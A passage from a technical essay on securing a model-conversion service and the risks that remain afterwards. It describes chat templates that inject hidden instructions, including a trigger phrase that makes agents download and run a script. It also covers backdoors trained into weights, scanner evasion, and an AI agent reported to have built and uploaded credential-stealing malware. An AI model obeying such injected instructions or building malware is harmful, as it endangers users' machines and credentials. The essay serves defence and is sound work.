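Exploiting that flaw required control of the container image, which a conversion service would not give to its users. Conversion doesn't need a graphics card, so the operator can also leave out Nvidia's software. But the two cases show that the machine under the sandbox matters too. It should run nothing except conversions and hold no passwords for other systems. Ben-Sasson and Riancho also advise against relying on a container alone and recommend virtual machines or tools such as gVisor.

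Even a perfect sandbox leaves two problems. A hostile file can make a job run forever or fill the memory, so each job needs limits on time, memory and output size. The converter's output may also be wrong, on purpose or by accident.

### Checking the output as data

HiddenLayer could disable the size check in 2024 because the check ran in the same process that had loaded the pickle. The pickle's code would not be able to reach a checker in a separate process. That checker should treat the bytes it receives as if an attacker had written them.

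Safetensors is simple enough for this. Hugging Face's *tensor.rs* reads the header and applies the checks below without interpreting the weights. The middle column uses the 97-byte file from earlier, which has a 65-byte header and one 2×3 tensor.

| Check | In the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The header is at most 100,000,000 bytes long | 65 bytes | A huge header that exhausts the reader's memory |
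| The header fits inside the file | 8 + 65 = 73, which is less than 97 | Reading past the end of the file |
| The header is valid text and valid JSON | It is | Confusion over a malformed header |
| Each tensor starts where the previous one ended | The only tensor starts at 0 | Overlapping tensors, or hidden data between them |
| The shape and number type match the tensor's length | 2 × 3 × 32 bits = 192 bits, or 24 bytes | A tensor that claims more data than it has |
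| Nothing follows the last tensor | 8 + 65 + 24 = 97 | A second file appended to the first |

The multiplication in the fifth check can overflow. A tensor with 2³² rows and 2³² columns would have 2⁶⁴ entries, and a 64-bit counter wraps round to zero at that number. The original library could therefore have accepted this shape for a tensor with no data. Dahlgren and colleagues reported this kind of overflow in 2023, and the library now detects it and rejects the file.

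A checker should be stricter than the library in a few places. The specification requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but Hugging Face's developers have left the test for this commented out. The specification also forbids two tensors with the same name, but warns that some programs may not enforce this. Dahlgren and colleagues found that when two entries have the same name, Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the second, while a popular Go reader keeps the first. The same file could therefore load as two different models. The header may also contain free text, where hostile code could put anything.

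The checker can deal with all three by discarding the converter's header and writing a new one from the names, types and shapes it has read. Dangerzone similarly builds a new PDF from pixels instead of passing on a PDF from the sandbox.

This is a small amount of code to trust. Hugging Face's comparison of formats lists about 400 lines for the safetensors library and 210,000 for HDF5, the format used in the July 2026 attack. The first number is probably out of date, since one file in the library now has more than 600 lines including comments, but the gap is still very large. The library is written in Rust, which prevents most memory bugs, and the 2023 audit rated it "strong" for memory safety. A bug is still possible, so the checker should have no secrets or network access either.

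A valid file can still hold the wrong weights. Nothing in the table depends on the weights' values, and the library accepts even infinite or NaN values.

### The publisher and its token

Only the publisher holds the bot's token. It should offer the rest of the service a single operation, which proposes a checked safetensors file for the repository in the original request. It never gives out the token, just as OpenSSH's monitor never gives out the signing key.

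The repository's name has to come from the original request, never from the converter. Otherwise, hostile code in the converter could direct the pull request to any repository, making the publisher a confused deputy. The publisher should also write the pull request's title and description itself and accept only one proposal per job.

This would have stopped attackers from impersonating the bot. An attacker who controlled the converter could at most propose a valid safetensors file to the repository someone had asked to convert.

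A token that works only on that repository would also limit the damage from a bug in the publisher. It is unclear whether a fine-grained token could let the bot open pull requests on a single repository that someone else owns, though Hugging Face runs the hub and could presumably add this. Without it, the publisher would need a broad token, and its own code would have to restrict each job to one repository. That would still be much safer than the 2024 arrangement, but a serious bug in the publisher could expose every public repository again.

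The publisher would still propose altered weights under the bot's name if they came in a valid file, so it cannot fix the problem of trust in that name.

### Are the weights right?

With a new sandbox for each job, hostile code can alter only the conversion of its own file. Whoever wrote that file also chose its weights and could have put a backdoor in them directly. So the four-part design already prevents the worst version of this attack, in which one person's file changes another person's model.

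The weights are still worth checking, because the converter may have ordinary bugs, like the one that deleted the longer of two tensors, and the isolation between jobs may fail. An attacker could also upload a PyTorch file with good weights that people have tested, plus code that writes different weights during conversion. The altered version would then carry the name of an official bot. Two remedies seem possible, but nobody appears to have tested either on a real conversion service.

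One option is to compare the new file with the raw numbers in the old one. The checker could get the original PyTorch archive from the fetcher, ignore the pickle and read the separate blocks of numbers as plain bytes. For most tensors, the bytes in the safetensors file should match one of those blocks exactly. If the converter had changed even one number in such a tensor, no block would match it.

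How well this works depends on the tensor:

| Case | Result of comparing bytes |
|---|---|
| A tensor that fills its own block | Exact match |
| Five numbers from a tensor of 999 | Match with part of a block |
| The even numbers from a block holding 1 to 9 | False alarm, because the numbers are not next to each other in the block |
| Two tensors of the same size with their names swapped | Match, although the model is now wrong |
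| A tensor missing from the new file | A block with no match, which may also be harmless training data |

The swapped names are the most serious gap, because a language model typically has many layers of identical shape, and swapping two of them would ruin the model. Only the pickle records which name belongs to which block. The checker could read that record with Python's disassembler, which does not run the pickle, and accept only the standard pattern of instructions for rebuilding a tensor. It would then have all the information needed to write the safetensors file itself. The operator could therefore use the checker to convert ordinary files and keep the sandbox for unusual ones.

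Comparing the raw entries is also risky because the checker has to open an attacker's ZIP archive, and its ZIP reader may interpret a malformed archive differently from PyTorch's. The comparison should therefore run in another sandbox without secrets, and a file that the ZIP reader can't open should fail the check.

The other remedy is to convert the model twice and compare the results. Hugging Face's library sorts tensors by data type and then by name, so two runs that haven't been tampered with should put them in the same order. Free-text entries in the header might still come out in a different order, so the comparison should cover the tensors rather than the whole files.

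Repeating the conversion in a fresh sandbox would have exposed the 2024 attack on other people's models, because only the hijacked run would have changed the weights. Repeating the conversion would do little against hostile code in the file itself, which would run both times and could make the same change.

The second conversion is more useful if it uses different software, because an attack on one loader may not work on another. The model's owner could also run the second conversion on their own machine, but the operator would have to publish the exact converter it uses. The Freedom of the Press Foundation already does the equivalent for Dangerzone by signing its sandbox images and making them reproducible, so anyone can rebuild an image and confirm that it matches the published one.

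Even if both remedies succeed, they show only that the new file holds the same weights as the old one, not that those weights were trustworthy.

### The same rules for dynamic scanners

A dynamic scanner also runs hostile code on purpose, so its sandbox needs the same restrictions. The model and its libraries should be in the sandbox before the scan begins, and the token for downloading private models should stay with a fetcher outside it. Google uses the gVisor sandbox similarly, to scan Gmail attachments for viruses, according to Métaireau and colleagues.

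Hostile code in a model may be able to falsify a scanner's verdict. The tracer that Casey and colleagues built relied partly on Python's `settrace`, which runs in the same process as the model, so code in a pickle could turn it off. Recording system calls from a separate process is safer. gVisor already intercepts every system call, so recording them there would put the recorder outside everything the model can normally reach. A program outside the sandbox should then read the log and decide the verdict.

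A suspicious log is more trustworthy than a clean one. If the log shows an attempt to give an outside machine command-line access, the operator can act on it. A log with nothing suspicious may mean that the model is harmless, that its code is set to run at another time, or that the code tampered with the log. A scan that ends early or leaves a gap in the log should count as a failed scan, not a clean one.

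The component that puts the label on the hub needs only a token limited to labelling. If the token could also change repositories, hostile code that obtained it could use it to attack the hub's users.

### What the separation costs

Starting a new sandbox for every job has become much faster. In November 2026, gVisor's developers reported that they could restore a saved sandbox with 2 GiB of memory from a slow disk in 939 milliseconds, down from 5,106. When the saved copy was already in the machine's memory, restoring it took 71 milliseconds.

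Restoring a saved sandbox suits conversion because much of the normal start-up time is spent loading Python libraries. Modal, a cloud company that uses gVisor, gives this as the main reason restoring is faster than starting from scratch. An operator could start one sandbox, load PyTorch, save the sandbox's state before any untrusted file arrives, and restore a new copy for each job. In gVisor's *checkpoint restore* documentation, each restore goes into a new container. The saved state must not contain tokens, because every copy would contain them too.

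This delay is trivial at the scale of the 2024 service. SFconvertbot made 42,657 contributions over about 11 months, or roughly 130 a day. If each was one conversion, restoring from a slow disk would add about two minutes a day in total. On a much larger scale, Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents, although it had to fix compatibility problems that affected about 1.7% of its test cases.

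In *runsc*, the developer shayonj has proposed keeping gVisor's central process alive from one container to the next, which would save more time. That makes sense for a company running its own code hundreds of times. In a conversion service, the saving isn't worth the risk, because an attacker who had taken over that process might still control it when the next user's model arrived.

Handling large files adds more overhead than starting the sandbox. Privilege separation barely slowed OpenSSH, but Provos and colleagues point out that its two processes never exchange large amounts of data. A conversion service has to pass the whole model from one part to the next. A 10-gigabyte model needs about 20 gigabytes of storage for the old and new files, and the checker has to read the new file again, or both files if it compares the weights. Passing an open file avoids some copying, but only between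 parts on the same machine. gVisor also slows programs that read and write a lot, and its developers give no figure for a job like model conversion.

Dangerzone had a similar problem when it stored all the pixels on disk before building the PDF, because long documents could fill the disk. It now builds the PDF while the sandbox is still drawing pages. A conversion service could likewise check tensors as they arrive, but the publisher would have to wait until the output ends, because the checker can't rule out extra data after the last tensor before then.

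Private repositories are the hardest case because the user still has to trust the service with a token. The fetcher needs it to read the model, and the publisher needs it to propose the result. A fine-grained token for that one repository would limit the damage from a leak. The service could also return the converted file as a download for the user to upload, so that the publisher wouldn't need the token.

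The converter has to read the private weights. Without network access, hostile code in the model can't send them anywhere, but the operator must also delete the temporary files and keep the model's contents out of error messages. An owner who doesn't want to share the weights at all can run the converter on their own computer. The same restrictions are needed there, because a container with access to the owner's home folder and the internet would expose more than the 2024 service did.

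## What risks remain after a model has been converted?

Conversion produces a weights file without executable code and leaves the rest of the repository unchanged. The repository can also contain a configuration file that describes the model's structure, a template for formatting conversations, a page of instructions and Python programs. The original pickle file usually remains, because the conversion service adds a safetensors file without deleting the pickle. A user can therefore load safe weights and still run an attacker's code from another file in the repository.

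### Python files that come with a model

The `transformers` library includes code for many kinds of model, but a model with an unusual design may need code that the library doesn't have. The model's owner can put that code in the repository as Python files and name them in the configuration. The library doesn't run these files by default, so a user who wants the model has to turn on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The files can then do anything the user's own programs can do.

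In November 2026 JFrog found an attacker relying on the `trust_remote_code` option, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of its report, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). On November 24 a new account published a fake Llama model whose configuration pointed to Python files that collected passwords and keys from the machine. Anyone who loaded the model with that option turned on would have run those files before the library read any weights. The attacker had also put the same code in two pickle files, which PyTorch's restricted loader blocks.

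JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test triggered the code, which published the agent's API key and database password. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning because there was no pickle for a scanner to inspect. A conversion service could not have helped, since there was nothing to convert. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day. The two repositories meant to receive stolen data were empty, so JFrog knew of no victims.

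The attack could also have stolen data from model servers that were allowed to contact only Hugging Face, a common form of isolation. The code sent stolen data to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, using a write token stored in the malicious files. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the hub while blocking uploads.

### A script that the user has to run

In May 2026 an attacker spread malware through a script that users were told to run to load a model. The attack didn't use any feature of a model library, so the format of the weights made no difference. The repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The instructions differed only in telling users to run the script.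 On Windows, it downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials.

The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The number of people who ran the script is unknown and could be far below 244,000. The high counts may still have helped the attack, since people often treat a high download count as a sign that a model is trustworthy.

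A scanner would have had trouble judging this repository from its files because the script took its instructions from a public web page. The attacker could edit that page without making a new commit, which is what triggers Hugging Face's scans. The program that the script downloaded also looked for signs of a debugger, a virtual machine or a sandbox. This check was in a Windows program rather than in a model, but it shows that attackers who use the hub know how to evade dynamic scanners.

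Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script, all uploaded about two weeks earlier.

### Configuration files that bypass the user's refusal

A user who leaves `trust_remote_code` off expects a Hugging Face library to run only its own code. In 2026 researchers found several flaws in two of these libraries that allowed other code to run even with the setting off.

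The most serious flaw in `transformers` let a configuration file make the library download and run Python code from another repository. The user only had to load the model normally and saw no warning. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains that the library copied every field from the downloaded configuration into its own settings, including one meant only for internal use. That setting could name a repository containing "kernels", small programs that speed up a model's calculations, and the library ran whatever code it found there.

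The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that had the optional `kernels` package installed. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0, on March 4, 2026, about three months before the security company Pluto published its findings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's narrower range is probably right, because Pluto traced the vulnerable code to version 4.56.0.

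Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix. That figure greatly overstates the number of exposed machines, since the `kernels` package was downloaded only about 1.7 million times in the same period. But Pluto says the package is most common on servers with graphics cards, which often hold valuable credentials. The slow uptake of the fix is more worrying, because vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months later.

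A second flaw, published in June, affected the code in `transformers` 5.2.0 that loads LightGlue, a model for matching points between images. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) reports that a malicious repository could override the user's `trust_remote_code` setting and run its own code.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, had a different weakness. It checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the code in a later step, so an attacker could succeed with any code that the loader ran but the check had missed. This resembles the mismatches between scanners and loaders that Liu's team exploited. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe three flaws with this cause:

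- The check ignored a file with one particular name, but the loader ran it. The model then worked normally, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.
- The library fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests. A repository's owner could add malicious code after the check and before the second request.
- The check looked in the wrong place when a user combined a model with code from another repository, and did not run at all when a user loaded a model from a local folder.

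The second flaw gave the attacker only about 0.3 seconds, and worked only if the user didn't already have the files. An attacker therefore could not reliably target a particular person. But the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly add the code and quickly remove it until some users' downloads coincided with that interval. A user who requests one fixed version of the repository avoids the problem, because both requests then return files from that version.

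Because of the local-folder flaw, a company that loaded approved copies of models from its own disks would have lost the check completely. This is awkward because downloading a model before loading it seems more careful.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw in Diffusers 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to April 30, 2026, while *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) dates it to May 1. Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in `transformers` that let an owner replace the code after a user had agreed to run it. The library printed a warning about the new version but ran it anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged this flaw.

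None of these flaws depends on how the weights are stored, so an attacker could exploit them through a repository containing only safetensors files. They also matter to any conversion service that test-runs the converted model with the repository's own configuration. Hugging Face's script dropped its test run before the vulnerable `kernels` code existed, but a service that adds one should keep it in the sandbox.

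### Chat templates and hidden bytes

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text a language model receives. It uses Jinja2, the template tool that OpenAI's models exploited in the dataset worker. The programs that run GGUF models usually render templates in a restricted engine with no access to the operating system, but a template can still add instructions to the conversation that the user never sees in the chat window.

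GGUF files store the chat template with the weights. Models in safetensors or PyTorch format have the same kind of template in a separate file, as Düzgün points out, so converting the weights leaves it unchanged. Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* credits an earlier post with showing how little most practitioners can see of the instructions their models receive while running.

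In November 2026 Düzgün's project, Malspark, found real attacks of this kind from two Hugging Face accounts. The first, Mir2k, uploaded two models with a Windows trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of the computer) after the last tensor. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of a file listed in the file's header, so it ignored the extra bytes and the models worked normally. A few days later Mir2k changed the templates to instruct the models to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the trojan if the user ran it.

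*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the trojan could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks on a computer. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted an instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

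Safetensors protects against only part of the Mir2k attack. An attacker could not hide a program in extra bytes at the end of a safetensors file, because the loader rejects files that have them. Malspark's tool offers similar protection for GGUF by rebuilding the file with the same weights and no extra bytes. But an attacker could still pair a normal safetensors file with a malicious template that directs the user to download the trojan from elsewhere.

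### What the Malspark scan covered

Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious GGUF models. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so the rate was about one in 45,000. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports that the scan also read 572,184 chat templates without running them.

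People or programs had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by November 27. Malspark put "2400+ Victims" in the title of its report, but explained in the text that the figure counts downloads, not people. Loading the files did no harm on its own, and copies of the Mir2k models downloaded before November 26 contained the trojan without the template that would trigger it. The number of infected computers is unknown.

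Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on these files. One reason may be their size. Cornelißen, citing Hugging Face's documentation, writes that the hub scans only files under 2 GB, but where Hugging Face describes its malware scanning, it promises to cover every file and mentions no limit. A 2 GB limit would exclude many language models from the scan. Compression also hid the trojan in one of the two Mir2k models from scanners that look for known byte patterns.

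The result of five should not be taken as a count of all the malware on the hub. Malspark's method could have missed several kinds of attack:

- The scan covered public repositories at one moment. It could not find models that Hugging Face had already removed, such as JFrog's from two days earlier, or a template that an attacker planned to change later. Mir2k made its changes on the day of the scan.
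- A command to download a program stands out in a template. An instruction that makes a model recommend an unsafe product or give subtly wrong advice is harder to tell from a legitimate one.
- Attackers can hide data in the weights themselves. Düzgün cites research from 2021 that stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's numbers. A check for bytes after the last tensor would not find it, and exact conversion would preserve it.

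The scan also tells us little about malicious pickles, which Ali and Case found at a much higher rate among models uploaded that spring.

Removing a model from one hub doesn't remove it from others, or from the computers of people who already have it. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 28, when the download count had reached 2,807. A copy of one timdedid model was still available the next day on Ollama, another site that distributes models. Cornelißen confirmed that the copy's fingerprint matched the malicious file's.

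### Weights trained to misbehave

An attacker can also train a backdoor into a model before uploading it. The backdoor consists of ordinary weights, so a file scanner has no suspicious function or extra data to detect. A correct conversion copies the backdoor exactly. A hijacked converter could add a backdoor during conversion.

A malicious template can produce a similar effect without any training, as the timdedid models did with their trigger phrase. A template is easier to defend against because a person can read and replace it. Finding a backdoor in the weights requires testing the model's behavior, and a test can easily miss the input that triggers the backdoor.

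If a backdoored model issues commands through an agent, running it in a sandbox limits what those commands can reach. But isolation doesn't stop a person from believing a wrong answer. A facial-recognition model with a backdoor would still let the wrong person through, however well the operator had isolated the server.

### What conversion still prevents

Conversion remains worthwhile because a malicious pickle needs so little from its victim. With an unrestricted loader, the code runs as soon as someone loads the file, and many popular repositories still contain pickles. The recent attacks without pickle needed more:

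- Victims of the fake OpenAI repository had to run a script.
- JFrog's second model needed a user who had turned on `trust_remote_code`.
- Mir2k's victims had to run a command that the model printed.
- The timdedid models needed an agent with permission to run commands.

Each of these steps gives a careful user a chance to stop. This protection is limited because people run scripts from strangers every day and agents may run commands without asking.

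The flaws in `transformers` and Diffusers are the exception, because loading a model in the ordinary way could trigger some of them. Pluto Security argues that this made the flaw it reported more dangerous than the fake OpenAI repository, which it says reached 244,000 downloads despite an obviously suspicious script. Its comparison of what the victim has to do is fair, but the download figure is weak support because the attacker had probably inflated it. These flaws can also be fixed without breaking ordinary models, whereas removing pickle's function calls would break those models.

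Conversion also makes the rest of the repository easier to check, because configurations, templates and Python files are mostly short text files that a person can read. A reader can still miss a malicious entry, since the field that triggered the `transformers` flaw looked like a normal technical setting. A program that needs only the weights can avoid these files by reading the safetensors file directly and using its own trusted code for the model.

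The table shows how far each defence addresses each risk. "Isolation" here means running the model in a sandbox without credentials or unnecessary network access.

| Remaining risk | Scanning | Conversion to safetensors | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original pickle, left in the repository | Partly | Yes, if the user loads only the new file | Limits the damage |
| Python files that the configuration names | Partly; pickle scanners don't cover them | No | Limits the damage |
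| Flaws in how a library reads configurations | Only for known tricks; updating the library is the fix | No | Limits the damage |
| A script that the instructions tell users to run | Partly; the script may fetch malware later | No | Limits the damage if the user runs it in the sandbox |
| A malicious chat template | Partly; obvious commands are easiest to find | No | Limits an agent's actions, but not bad advice |
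| Bytes after the last tensor | Yes, if the scanner checks where the tensors end | Yes | Limits the damage if something runs them in the sandbox |
| Weights trained to misbehave | No | No | Limits an agent's actions, but not wrong answers |
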